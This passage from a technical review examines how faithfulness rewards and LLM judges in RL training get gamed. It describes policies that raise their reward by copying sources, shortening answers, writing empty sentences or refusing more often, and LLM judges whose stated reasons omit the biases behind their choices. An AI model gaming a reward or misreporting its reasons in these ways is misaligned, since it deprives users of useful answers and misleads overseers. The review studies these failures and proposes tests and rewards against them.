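| Model | Entailed, according to the checker | Supported, according to people | Coverage | Density | Length (tokens) |
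|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 0.69 | 0.79 | 21.7 |
| Strong KL penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 20.1 |
| Weak KL penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 17.7 |

The summaries used more words from the articles but copied hardly any long strings. Density stayed below 1, which is very low. People also judged more of the weak-penalty model's summaries to contain the important information (78.0%, up from 61.6%) and to be concise (61.0%, up from 35.0%). A faithfulness reward therefore doesn't always lead to copying or worse summaries.

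One explanation, suggested by the theory, is that training had little copying to increase because the supervised model almost never copied long strings. Copying is also less useful on XSum, because its creators removed each article's opening sentence to use as the summary, and often no single remaining sentence could replace it. Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, already had a copy share of 38.8% before training, and the passages it was given often contained sentences that answered the question directly.

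Roit and colleagues also trained a model on Reddit posts, where the supervised summaries already copied more. Density rose modestly, from 3.86 to 4.14, and the checker's approval rose from 94.1% to 99.4%. The KL penalty may have limited the increase in copying, and the supervised summaries left little room for improvement. The two studies differed in their models, tasks and penalties, so it is impossible to say which difference kept copying low.

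### What the summaries lost

The summariser had its own shortcut, which was to omit details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the checker's verdict on a summary changed between one stage of training and the next, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail. One summary, for example, no longer mentioned that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter". In another 13, the model had replaced a detail with something more general, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts.

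Some of this is good editing, since a model that lacks information about where the astronauts landed should leave the location out, and the human raters liked the shorter summaries. But a reward for support doesn't discourage a model from also cutting details that aren't in doubt. When Roit and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter model with the same strong-penalty settings, its summaries shrank to half the length of the references, while the larger models' summaries changed only slightly in length.

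The checker also overestimated the real improvement. It accepted 94.7% of the weak-penalty model's summaries, while people considered only 56.6% supported. Some of the difference arose because raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. A majority of raters found unsupported material in 39 of the 100 summaries, and in 28 of these it was a small addition such as a name, number or job title. One summary called a man named in the article the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article didn't say so. The checker had accepted most of these additions, so training did not discourage them.

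### Training on an LLM's preferences

Lee and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary RLAIF. Their labeller was PaLM 2 L, a general-purpose language model, and it compared summaries instead of estimating support. Its most successful prompt defined four qualities:

- **Coherence:** the summary is easy to understand on its own and free of language errors.
- **Accuracy:** it says nothing that is not in the post, doesn't mix up people and isn't misleading.
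- **Coverage:** it includes the information a reader needs to understand the situation.
- **Overall quality:** it represents the post well, taking account of the other three and anything else that matters.

The labeller first explained which summary was better, then chose one. The prompt neither encouraged nor discouraged copying. With this prompt, the labeller agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time.

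Training on these preferences lengthened the summaries to an average of 164 characters, compared with 132 for the supervised model and 161 for a model trained on human preferences. People preferred them to the supervised model's summaries 71% of the time, partly because they were longer. Lee and colleagues estimate that the figure would be 59% if the summaries were equally long.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. Lee and colleagues noticed cases in which the model trained on human preferences invented a detail, such as the writer's age, and the one trained on AI preferences did not. They then asked people to rank both models' summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference. They did not include the supervised model, so the comparison can't show whether training on AI preferences improved accuracy.

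It is unknown whether training on these preferences makes a model copy more. In one published example, a teenager asks whether he or his mother is right about a computer he bought. The summaries from both preference-trained models end with "Who is right here?", copied word for word from the post's title, and the supervised model's summary does not. The model trained on AI preferences also reported the combined price of the computer and monitor as the price of the computer. A single example with both a copied phrase and a new mistake is not enough to support a general conclusion.

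### Why results from checkers don't settle the matter

Pham and colleagues and Roit and colleagues used checker scores, and showed that rewarding support can lead to copying, short answers, empty sentences or missing details. Lee and colleagues used LLM preferences, and length changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that the two kinds of feedback can have quite different effects. A labeller told to value coverage has a reason to reject the 14-word answers that earned Qwen3.5-9B almost full marks.

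But coverage doesn't rule out copying, because a long extract can cover a post well. The labeller's definition of accuracy also favours copied text whenever rewording introduces mistakes. OpenAI's 2019 labellers also compared whole summaries rather than scoring how well the source supported them, and the resulting models copied heavily. An LLM judge with Mistral-Small's preference could plausibly have the same effect, but showing this would require training a policy on such a judge's labels and measuring the policy's copy share before and after training.

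Inspecting the reward model is unlikely to be enough to show how the trained policy will behave. Lee and colleagues compared labels from their detailed prompt with labels from a short one that asked only which summary was better. The reward model trained on the short prompt's labels agreed with human preferences 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels. Yet people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues also found that their policies had learned to end summaries with meaningless full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward model scored such summaries higher. They removed these with a program before people rated the summaries. Copied sentences are harder to spot than stray punctuation because someone has to compare the summary with the source to find them.

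## Tests that reveal a preference for copying

A tester needs pairs of texts that differ only in wording to find out whether a judge favours copied text for its wording or its accuracy. A developer can run this test before the judge labels any training data, while the judge is still easy to replace.

### A matched-pair test

Each pair contains a sentence copied from the source and a paraphrase that makes the same claims at the same length. The opening of the bridge story would give:

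- Copy: "The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs."
- Paraphrase: "Town councillors decided on Tuesday that Mill Lane bridge must shut for repair work."

The verbatim copy and the paraphrase each have 14 words, and the paraphrase shares no more than three words in a row with the source. Before the test, two people compare every paraphrase with the source and throw out any pair in which one text claims more than the other.

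The judge sees the source, the copy and the paraphrase twice, with the copy and paraphrase in reverse order the second time, and may call a tie. Each judgment scores 1 if the judge picks the copy, 0 if it picks the paraphrase and 0.5 for a tie. The pair's score is the average of the two judgments, which cancels candidate-order bias. An average of 0.5 over all pairs means no overall preference.

If a language model wrote the paraphrases, the judge might favor their style, which could hide a preference for copying. To remove this effect, the tester makes a second version of the source in which the paraphrase replaces the original sentence, so that each wording is the copy in one version. Suppose a judge picks the original wording 70% of the time with the original source and 56% with the altered one. With the altered source, the paraphrase is the copy, and the judge picks it the other 44% of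 the time. On average, the copy wins (70 + 44)/2 = 57% of the time, and the judge's general preference for either wording cancels out.

A judge may answer differently when asked which text the source supports better than when asked which is the better summary, so it is worth running the test with both questions. A judge that favours copies when asked about support is applying a paraphrase penalty.

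### Variants for other faults

Other pairs can expose the two remaining errors that people describe as mistaking copying for faithfulness, and a fourth design tests for lead bias.

| What the judge sees | Question | Sign of a fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy and a paraphrase with the same claims | Which does the source support better? | It favours the copy | Paraphrase penalty |
| A misleading extract and an accurate paraphrase | Which does the source support better? | It picks the extract or calls a tie | Accepting a misleading extract |
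| An accurate but incomplete extract and a complete paraphrase | Which is the better summary? | It picks the extract | Treating faithfulness as quality |
| One summary, with its evidence at the opening of the source and then in the middle | Does the source support this? | The score falls when the evidence moves | Lead bias |

For the misleading extract, a tester could use the Everest summary that made the climbers' failure look like the reason for the clean-up. The paraphrase might be "An Indian army team will climb Everest to collect rubbish that climbers left behind."

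The position test needs sources whose parts make sense in any order, such as product reviews or sets of separate articles. Moving the first paragraph of a news story leaves later pronouns without a referent, so a careful human reader might also lower the score. The test should include both false and accurate summaries. If the judge accepts more of both when the evidence comes first, it is more lenient toward summaries of the opening rather than better at reading it.

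### How many pairs the test needs

A small preference matters because training can enlarge it, but it takes a large test to find one. To tell a 55% preference from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference (80% *power*), the number of pairs is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. Stronger preferences take far fewer pairs to detect, about 190 for a 60% preference and about 115 for 63%, which is roughly what Mistral-Small showed. Pham and colleagues found that preference using 404 pairs. A test of that size would miss a true 55% preference about half the time.

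Only pairs on which the judge reaches a clear verdict count toward the 780. If it calls a tie or contradicts itself on 40% of pairs, the tester needs about 1,300 in total. The pairs must also be independent. The two showings of a pair therefore count as one observation, and several pairs from the same document count for less than the same number from different documents. With m pairs per document and a correlation of ρ between their results, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many pairs. Four pairs per document and a correlation of 0.1 would raise 780 to about 1,000.

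The test with misleading extracts can be smaller, because a sound judge should choose the paraphrase nearly every time. With 80 pairs, the margin of error is about seven points for a judge that is right 90% of the time. The summaries in *Extractive is not Faithful* that annotators marked for incorrect coreference or discourse would supply most or all of these pairs.

### Auditing preference data that already exists

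A developer who has already collected preference data can look for a bias without asking the judge anything more. For each pair of outputs, the developer measures how much they differ in copy share, length, faithfulness and the average position in the source of the sentences they draw on. A logistic regression then estimates how each difference affects the label:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ Δcopy + b₂ Δposition + b₃ Δlength + b₄ Δfaithfulness

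Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the first output, Δ means the first output's value minus the second's, and a accounts for any preference for the first slot. The coefficient b₁ estimates the judge's preference for copying when the two outputs are alike in the other three respects.

If the regression omits the faithfulness term, a sound judge can look biased toward copying. When each pair has one copied and one authored sentence, with the error rates in RAGTruth, a judge that chooses only by support picks the copy about 55% of the time. A regression on copying alone would give a b₁ of about 0.20, and the developer would conclude that the judge favors copied wording. Adding faithfulness to the regression reduces b₁ to zero, because copies win exactly half of the pairs in which support is equal.

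The faithfulness scores must come from somewhere other than the judge. If the developer uses the judge's own scores, a paraphrase penalty will lower the scores of reworded outputs and make the judge's choices look justified. A separate checker with the same fault causes the same problem. Even an unbiased checker leaves some of the error if it is inaccurate. If a checker correctly labels 75% of supported sentences and 75% of unsupported ones, copies in the example above would still win about 53% of the pairs in which the checker gives both sentences the same verdict. Human labels for a random sample of the pairs are therefore more useful than automatic scores for all of them.

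A regression can also miss a real bias toward copying. If reworded answers tend to be more complete and the judge scores complete answers higher, that effect may offset the bias and leave b₁ near zero. Controlling for completeness helps, but the answers may still differ in ways nobody measured. Matched pairs give stronger evidence because they hold the content fixed.

The position coefficient needs care too, since a preference for the opening of a news story may be sound.

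### Comparing systems that copy equally

Comparisons between whole systems have the same problem. Ladhak and colleagues scored several summarisers on Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence. They used three automatic metrics: an entailment model, FactCC, and DAE, which checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. On all three, systems with higher coverage tended to score higher. A new training method could therefore appear to improve faithfulness when it had only taught the model to copy more.

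They solved this by comparing each system with a control that copies the same amount. The control comes from the four models mentioned earlier, each trained on summaries with a different level of coverage. All four started from the language model BART, and none had special training in faithfulness. For 200 articles, three annotators judged whether the source supported each model's output. The researchers then plotted faithfulness against coverage and joined the four points into a trade-off curve.

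On Gigaword, the four models had coverage of 50.3%, 60.6%, 73.6% and 86.9%, and faithfulness of 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%. The curve of faithfulness against coverage flattens as coverage rises, so extra copying adds less and less faithfulness. A system's *effective faithfulness* is how far its faithfulness is above or below the curve at its own level of coverage.

The table shows the results of this test for a baseline trained on all the data and three methods meant to improve on it. Loss truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, which often contain unsupported claims. DAE training uses only the words in each summary that the DAE metric accepts. Ladhak and colleagues' selector takes the outputs of the four control models and picks the most abstractive one that passes a version of FactCC fine-tuned on their human labels. The fourth column gives values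 read from straight lines drawn between the curve's points.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE training both beat the baseline by three or four points, but neither beat the control. On Wikihow, a collection of how-to articles, DAE training was above the curve and loss truncation was below it. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying more.

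The Gigaword figures don't quite show that. Faithfulness rose by 3.8 points from the baseline to loss truncation, but the curve rises by only 0.6 points between their coverage levels. Most of the gain came from closing the gap between the baseline and the curve, and it is unclear why a model trained on all the data started so far below models trained on a quarter of it. The sample is also only 200 articles, which gives each faithfulness figure a margin of error of roughly three to five points, so none of the differences in the last column is reliable except perhaps the baseline's.

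The case for the control itself is stronger, because without it the selector looks barely more faithful than the baseline (84.2% against 83.3%), although it copies far less. Ladhak and colleagues also used the human labels to pick the best of the four outputs for each article, choosing the most abstractive among the faithful ones. That raised faithfulness to 98% at a coverage of only 63.6%. At least one of the four models had produced a faithful headline for nearly every article, so the difficulty was in recognising it.

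The method works only if the training summaries vary in how much they copy. It also matches systems on coverage, but copy share or density would be a better basis for matching modern models.

A developer could use the same idea to check the effect of AI feedback. The starting model writes several answers to each question, and the developer selects a set with the same average copy share as the trained model's answers. If the trained model's answers are no more faithful than this set, copying is enough to explain the model's improvement.

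### Finding misleading extracts automatically

Most faithfulness metrics check sentences one at a time and pass anything copied, so Zhang and colleagues built *ExtEval* to detect misleading extracts. It adds up four sub-metrics that broadly follow the researchers' five types of problem. The last column gives each sub-metric's correlation with the human labels for its type.

| Sub-metric | What it looks for | Correlation |
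|---|---|---|
| IncorCorefEval | A word such as "they" or a phrase such as "the team" that refers to one thing in the article and another in the summary | 0.25 |
| IncomCorefEval | A person or thing that first appears in the summary as "they" or "the team", though the article had introduced it earlier | 0.48 |
| IncomDiscoEval | A linking word such as "but" without the neighbouring sentence it needs, or a clause without the one before it | 0.61 |
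| SentiBias | A gap between the average sentiment of the summary and that of the article | 0.14 |

The coreference checks use SpanBERT, a model that groups all mentions of the same person or thing. They run it on both the article and the summary, then compare the groups. The first three sub-metrics each give 0 or 1, and SentiBias gives a number between 0 and 1. IncomDiscoEval also detects incorrect discourse but doesn't distinguish it from incomplete discourse, and its correlation with the labels for incorrect discourse is only 0.20.

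ExtEval's total score correlated at 0.54 with the number of problem types that annotators found in a summary, compared with 0.37 for BERTScore, the best existing metric. But ExtEval is better at finding gaps than falsehoods. It flagged incorrect coreference in 32 summaries and was right about 28 of them, or 87.5%. Annotators had marked 60 such cases in the count used for this check, so ExtEval missed more than half. It found almost none of the summaries that mislead only through what they select, with a correlation of 0.04.

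That makes ExtEval more useful for collecting test material than for certifying a judge or a summary. A tester could run it over thousands of extracts, have people check the ones it flags, and use the confirmed ones in the misleading-extract test. A test set built only this way would leave out the cases hardest for programs to detect, so it should also include some that people found by reading.

### Rewriting answers to see what a reward model likes

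Reward models score an answer without explaining the score, so several research groups have tried to find out what the scores depend on. They rewrite an answer to change one attribute, then score it again.

A rewrite rarely changes only one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the reward model penalizes reviews that start with a vowel.

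Their solution is to rewrite the review twice. GPT-4o changed the corrected review back so that it started with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites have lost the typos, so comparing them correctly gives an effect of zero. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrelated changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score separately from the attribute being tested.

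Comparing public reward models' scores for answers with and without an attribute gave much larger effect estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness than rewriting answers twice did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Comparing the average scores of copied and authored answers could exaggerate a preference for copying in the same way.

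They did not test copying, and their method would need adapting to do so. Turning a paraphrase back into a copy means reproducing the source word for word. This would erase any corrections the rewriter had made, so the unrelated changes would no longer cancel. The matched-pair test avoids this problem by altering the source and leaving both answers unchanged.

RATE requires someone to choose the attributes in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose them. It reads two responses and suggests what the higher-scoring one does that the other doesn't, such as answering the question before giving background. A second language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. The researchers then used DPO to train the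 first model to favour the kinds of explanation that had passed.

For one reward model, 48.4% of the explanations from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both checks, compared with 35.6% of those from GPT-4o. The checks are fairly easy to pass, since any change in the right direction counts. If edits raised or lowered the reward at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass.

An explanation can pass without describing a bias. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer raised its reward from 0.3 to 3.0, as it should. To find biases, He and colleagues kept only explanations from pairs on which the reward model disagreed with people. For a 7-billion-parameter reward model, this left six suspicious response traits, including padding, formal language and overconfident wording.

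Of the six, "contextual mirroring" is the closest to copying. It means repeating details from the user's message to seem thorough. But mirroring adds text to an answer, while copying from a source replaces text the model would otherwise write. A longer list of 15 general preferences includes one for summaries that keep concrete details from the source, but the description of that preference doesn't distinguish quoting those details from rewording them.

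Copying doesn't appear on these lists, but that is weak evidence that it has no effect on reward models' scores. Of the 100 pairs behind the longer list, 80 came from a general-purpose preference dataset, in which many responses probably had no long document to copy from.

Three other recent studies examine different biases. None appears to have tested copying from a source, although their methods could probably be applied to it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found biases involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence, the styles of particular models and the order of answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a reward model's final layer to reduce its reliance on attributes such as length and confidence. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) addresses five style features, including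 the number of paragraphs.

### Why a judge's stated reasons are weak evidence

Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge can explain its choices, but experiments with false labels suggest that reading those explanations would often fail to reveal a bias.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers to Reddit questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The judges had to pick the better text in each pair and briefly explain why. The researchers added made-up labels, such as a date of 2025 for one text and 1950 for the other, and then swapped them. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled new and 42% when it was labeled old. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was attributed to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% when those labels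 were reversed.

The judges never mentioned a label in their reasons. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. A judge could fairly distrust a factual answer dated 1950, but an honest explanation would then have mentioned the date.

Some of the other shifts were only three to seven percentage points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The judge also had to give its choice before its reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. A judge that reasons first might give more informative explanations.

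*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found some exceptions. On the Reddit questions, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, respectively.

Neither study tested copying, where a judge's stated reasons would be even harder to interpret. A judge might write that an answer "stays close to the source" because it had checked every claim or because it had matched the wording. Rewording the answer and checking whether the verdict changes is more informative than asking the judge to explain its choice.

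### Warning signs during training

Tests on a judge can't fully predict what a policy will learn from it, so developers also need to watch the policy. Pham and colleagues track four signs that a model is raising its reward without writing more reliable sentences: more copying, shorter answers, more refusals and more empty sentences, which the question alone supports. They raise a flag when copying, refusals or empty sentences rise more than three percentage points above the starting model's level, or when answers are less than 85% as long as the starting model's.

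The table shows these signs on ASQA for the two models trained with GRPO and for an additional run of Qwen3.5-9B with a KL penalty. It also gives exact match and the results of a second checker not used in training. Bold figures cross one of the four thresholds.

| | Qwen3.5-9B before | No KL penalty | With KL penalty | Llama-3.1-8B before | No KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 99.8 |
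| Copy share | 38.8% | **72.8%** | 39.2% | 45.5% | 4.6% |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | **13.7** | **60.0** | 24.0 | **7.6** |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 0% | **14.7%** | 7.0% | 0% |
| Empty sentences | 21.5% | 18.1% | **28.5%** | 25.8% | **58.9%** |
| Authored sentences supported, second checker | 82.5% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 99.8% |
| Exact match | 45.5% | 27.6% | 41.8% | 35.2% | 0.5% |

Measuring only copy share would have missed two of the three failures. With the KL penalty, Qwen3.5-9B copied about as much as before but refused more than twice as often. Llama-3.1-8B nearly stopped copying and wrote empty sentences instead.

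The second checker missed all three. A held-out checker can reveal that a policy has learned to exploit one checker's quirks, but both checkers correctly accept empty and copied sentences. The second checker's scores are more useful for counting how many supported sentences per answer the model wrote itself. Over five question sets, training with the KL penalty reduced that count for Qwen3.5-4B from 2.16 to 1.59, even though the error rate of the model's own sentences fell from 7.0% to 3.1%.

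Two evaluations of the same untrained model differed by up to 2.7 points, close to the three-point threshold, so a small rise is a reason to measure again before stopping a run. Averages can also hide a problem that affects only some questions. With the KL penalty, the two Qwen models refused 44% to 76% of questions on the two sets where the starting models made the most errors, and at most 28% on the other three.

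People preferred the shorter summaries that Roit and colleagues' entailment reward produced, so shorter answers are not always worse. When a sign appears, the developer should therefore read a sample of answers and run a measure of usefulness that the reward doesn't include. Exact match was that measure in these three runs, and it fell in all of them.

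## Rewards and judging procedures that do not pay for copying

The simplest way to discourage copying is to lower the reward whenever a model copies. Pham and colleagues tried this and a KL penalty. Both kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying from increasing, but its answers got worse in other ways.

### Penalties that move the problem

On ASQA, the KL penalty held Qwen3.5-9B's copying steady but more than doubled its refusals. The penalty did not hold copying steady in the two Llama models. Averaged over five question sets, Llama-3.2-3B's copy share rose from 40% to 49%.

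A stronger KL penalty probably wouldn't help. Under the formula for the best possible policy, an answer's probability grows with exp(R/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, whatever earned the reward R. At the study's setting of β = 0.04, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 12. Raising β weakens both the shortcuts and any real improvement. Pham and colleagues based this argument on the formula and did not test larger values of β.

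Their copy penalty changes the reward to

R − λ × copy share

They set λ to the gap between the support rates of copied and authored sentences in the model's own samples, so that copied sentences would receive no more reward than authored ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071. After training, the model's copy share on ASQA fell from 38.8% to 11.8%, but it declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and its exact match fell from 45.5% to 20.2%. On ELI5, it declined to answer 95.4% of the questions.

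The reward itself explains why refusing was attractive. Before training, the checker accepted 95.8% of the model's copied sentences on ASQA and 84.7% of its authored ones. Ignoring short matches inside authored sentences, the expected rewards are:

- **An answer copied in full:** 0.958 − 0.071 = 0.887
- **An answer in the model's own words:** 0.847
- **A refusal that the checker accepts:** 1

The checker must have accepted most refusals, because the average reward after training was 92.0 out of 100. If refusals had earned nothing, the average could not have exceeded 35.5.

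The faithfulness reward gives credit for any sentence the checker can't reject, which includes quotations, empty statements and many refusals. Penalizing one of these doesn't reduce the reward for the others. The same copy penalty led the Llama models to write shorter answers, with relatively few refusals. Across four models and five question sets, the KL and copy penalties produced at least one shortcut in about nine cases out of ten. A developer could add penalties for refusals, brevity and emptiness, but would have to anticipate every shortcut and choose a weight for each.

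### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose paying only for the sentences they want the model to write. Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), modifies GRPO and scores each sentence in four steps:

1. **Copy test.** A copied sentence, meaning one with a copy share of at least one half, earns nothing.
2. **Vacuity test.** The checker reads the sentence with the question in place of the passages. If it finds the sentence supported, the sentence adds nothing to the question and earns nothing.
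3. **Support test.** The checker estimates the probability p that the passages support the sentence. At 0.5 or below, the sentence earns nothing. Above that, its credit is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5.
4. **Comparison.** The sentence's advantage is its credit minus the average credit of all sentences in all the answers to that question, divided by their standard deviation.

The credit is 0.26 when p is 0.6, 0.68 when p is 0.8, and 1 when p is 1. The model therefore gets more credit for a claim that passes with high confidence than for one that barely passes.

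The table compares two three-sentence answers to the question "Why is Mill Lane bridge closing?" The only passage is the bridge story, and the answers and checker probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Sentence | p | Credit | Advantage under ASC | Advantage under ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mill Lane bridge is closing. (empty) | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 | +1 |
| 1 | Engineers found cracks in two of its supports in March. (copied) | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 | +1 |
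| 1 | It should reopen in October. | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.13 | +1 |
| 2 | Two of its supports are cracked and need urgent repair. | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.13 | −1 |
| 2 | Buses face a detour until October. | 0.80 | 0.68 | +0.71 | −1 |
| 2 | A lorry caused the damage. (unsupported) | 0.05 | 0 | −0.99 | −1 |

Ordinary GRPO moves each answer as a whole, while ASC reinforces only the three good sentences, whichever answer they appear in.

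Dropping risky sentences is also no longer rewarded. Deleting the claim about the lorry would raise the group's average credit, so the advantages of the remaining good sentences would fall slightly, to 0.95 and 0.52.

A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest possible credit, so its advantage is negative whenever another sentence in the group gets any credit. If no sentence gets credit, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

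### What the new reward achieved

Pham and colleagues tested ASC on the same four models and five question sets as the other rewards, for a total of 20 combinations. Three of the question sets were not used in training. ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer by a median of 46%.

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five question sets. The sentence reward gives credit for each supported sentence separately but has no test for copying or vacuity. All four trained versions used the same KL penalty.

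| Training | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| Faithfulness reward | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 25.7% | 11.8% |
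| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 13.3% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty looks best by error rate alone, because a model that declines four in five questions makes few mistakes. ASC has no clear lead on this measure even over the sentence reward, which produced slightly lower average error rates on the other three models. But the sentence reward increased copying in all 20 combinations, while ASC reduced copying, empty sentences and refusals in all 20 and never shortened answers enough to cross the study's threshold.

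The rise in supported authored sentences overstates how much information readers gained. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number of these sentences rose 40%, but answers became only 12% longer. Part of the rise came from sentences the model wrote in place of ones it would otherwise have copied.

Two LLM judges comparing whole answers found no clear difference between ASC's answers and the originals, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. The lower figure comes from Mistral, which tends to favour copied text. ASC's answers also covered 46.8% of the key points in reference answers, compared with 45.0% before training. ASC reduced errors without making answers less useful, but the evidence that it made them more useful is weak.

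Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. They found 24.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's authored sentences on ELI5 unsupported after ASC training, compared with the 33.2% reported earlier for the original model, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). In 75 comparisons of whole answers, annotators preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times, a margin that could be due to chance. The other 41 were ties. They also preferred ASC to the ordinary faithfulness reward with a KL penalty, 28 times to 14.

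### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed parts of ASC one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B:

- **Without the copy test,** the average copy share was 33.3%, higher than before training.
- **Without the vacuity test,** empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts, doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.
- **With one advantage for the whole answer,** the model wrote more supported sentences, but its error rate rose on four of the five question sets.
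- **With full credit for any sentence above 0.5,** the error rate rose on all five, though copying hardly changed.

A model could pass the copy test by lightly altering its quotations. Pham and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. After ASC training, 9.2% of authored sentences had a copy share between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the threshold, compared with 11.3% before. Sentences very similar to a source sentence also became less common in 17 of the 20 combinations. But each model was trained on each question only once, and a longer run would give it more opportunity to learn to do this.

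ASC also rewards answering over refusing, even when refusing is right. According to the Gemma judge, the passages did not answer 85.4% of the questions the original models declined. ASC-trained models answered most of these anyway, and the judge preferred the original refusal, giving ASC a win rate of 32.3%. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for justified refusals but have not tested this. They also leave models larger than 9 billion parameters to future work.

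### Scoring usefulness separately

ASC changes which sentences earn a reward. A developer can also change what the judge must establish before an answer earns any reward. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* has an eligibility rule that disqualifies responses that fail to address the user's request and counts them as inaccurate, however well supported they are. It also checks support separately, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail a response. *The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps this procedure with different judges and a revised prompt.

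The leaderboard applies the eligibility rule after scoring support, but the order doesn't affect the result because a response must pass both checks. Averaging the two scores would be weaker because an empty answer with 1 for support and 0 for usefulness would get 0.5, the same as an answer with 0.5 for each. Multiplying the scores gives the empty answer 0 and the other 0.25.

An eligibility rule should catch answers like "A song was released" and most unjustified refusals. It does not target copying, and an extract that contains the requested information can pass both checks. The leaderboards use the rule to rank finished models. If developers used it as a training reward, a model might learn to do just enough to count as eligible. A graded score for usefulness would reward further improvement.

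### Recording evidence before choosing

A judge may reach a preference first and find reasons for it afterwards. Tapwal and colleagues try to prevent this with a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting or pointing to the passages behind each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. Using only those notes, which it can no longer change, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
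3. It combines the scores into a verdict and justifies it from the notes.

Under this procedure, padding a summary shifted the five judges' choices towards it by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 points under the standard prompt. The results for confident wording were almost identical. Simply telling judges to consider the four criteria increased the shift for padding to 9 to 14 points. The benefit therefore seems to come from fixing the evidence first, though the study gives no confidence intervals.

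The judges also called ties more often. Given two paraphrases of the same summary without labels, they called a tie 82% to 94% of the time, compared with almost never under the standard prompt. A tie is usually the right verdict for such pairs, but it leaves a developer with fewer preferences to train on.

The procedure has not been tested on copied text, and it could strengthen a judge's preference for copying. A judge that must quote evidence can match a copied sentence to the source immediately, but it may have to find and combine several passages to support an accurate paraphrase. A developer should run the matched-pair test with the procedure before relying on it.

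### Changing the preference data

Another approach keeps the training method and adds examples in which copying does not predict the better answer. He et al. build similar examples for other biases. They keep the preferred response, rewrite the rejected one to include the suspicious trait, check that the preferred response is still better, and retrain the reward model on the new pairs. They report that this reduced the model's susceptibility to known biases and largely preserved its general ability to evaluate answers.

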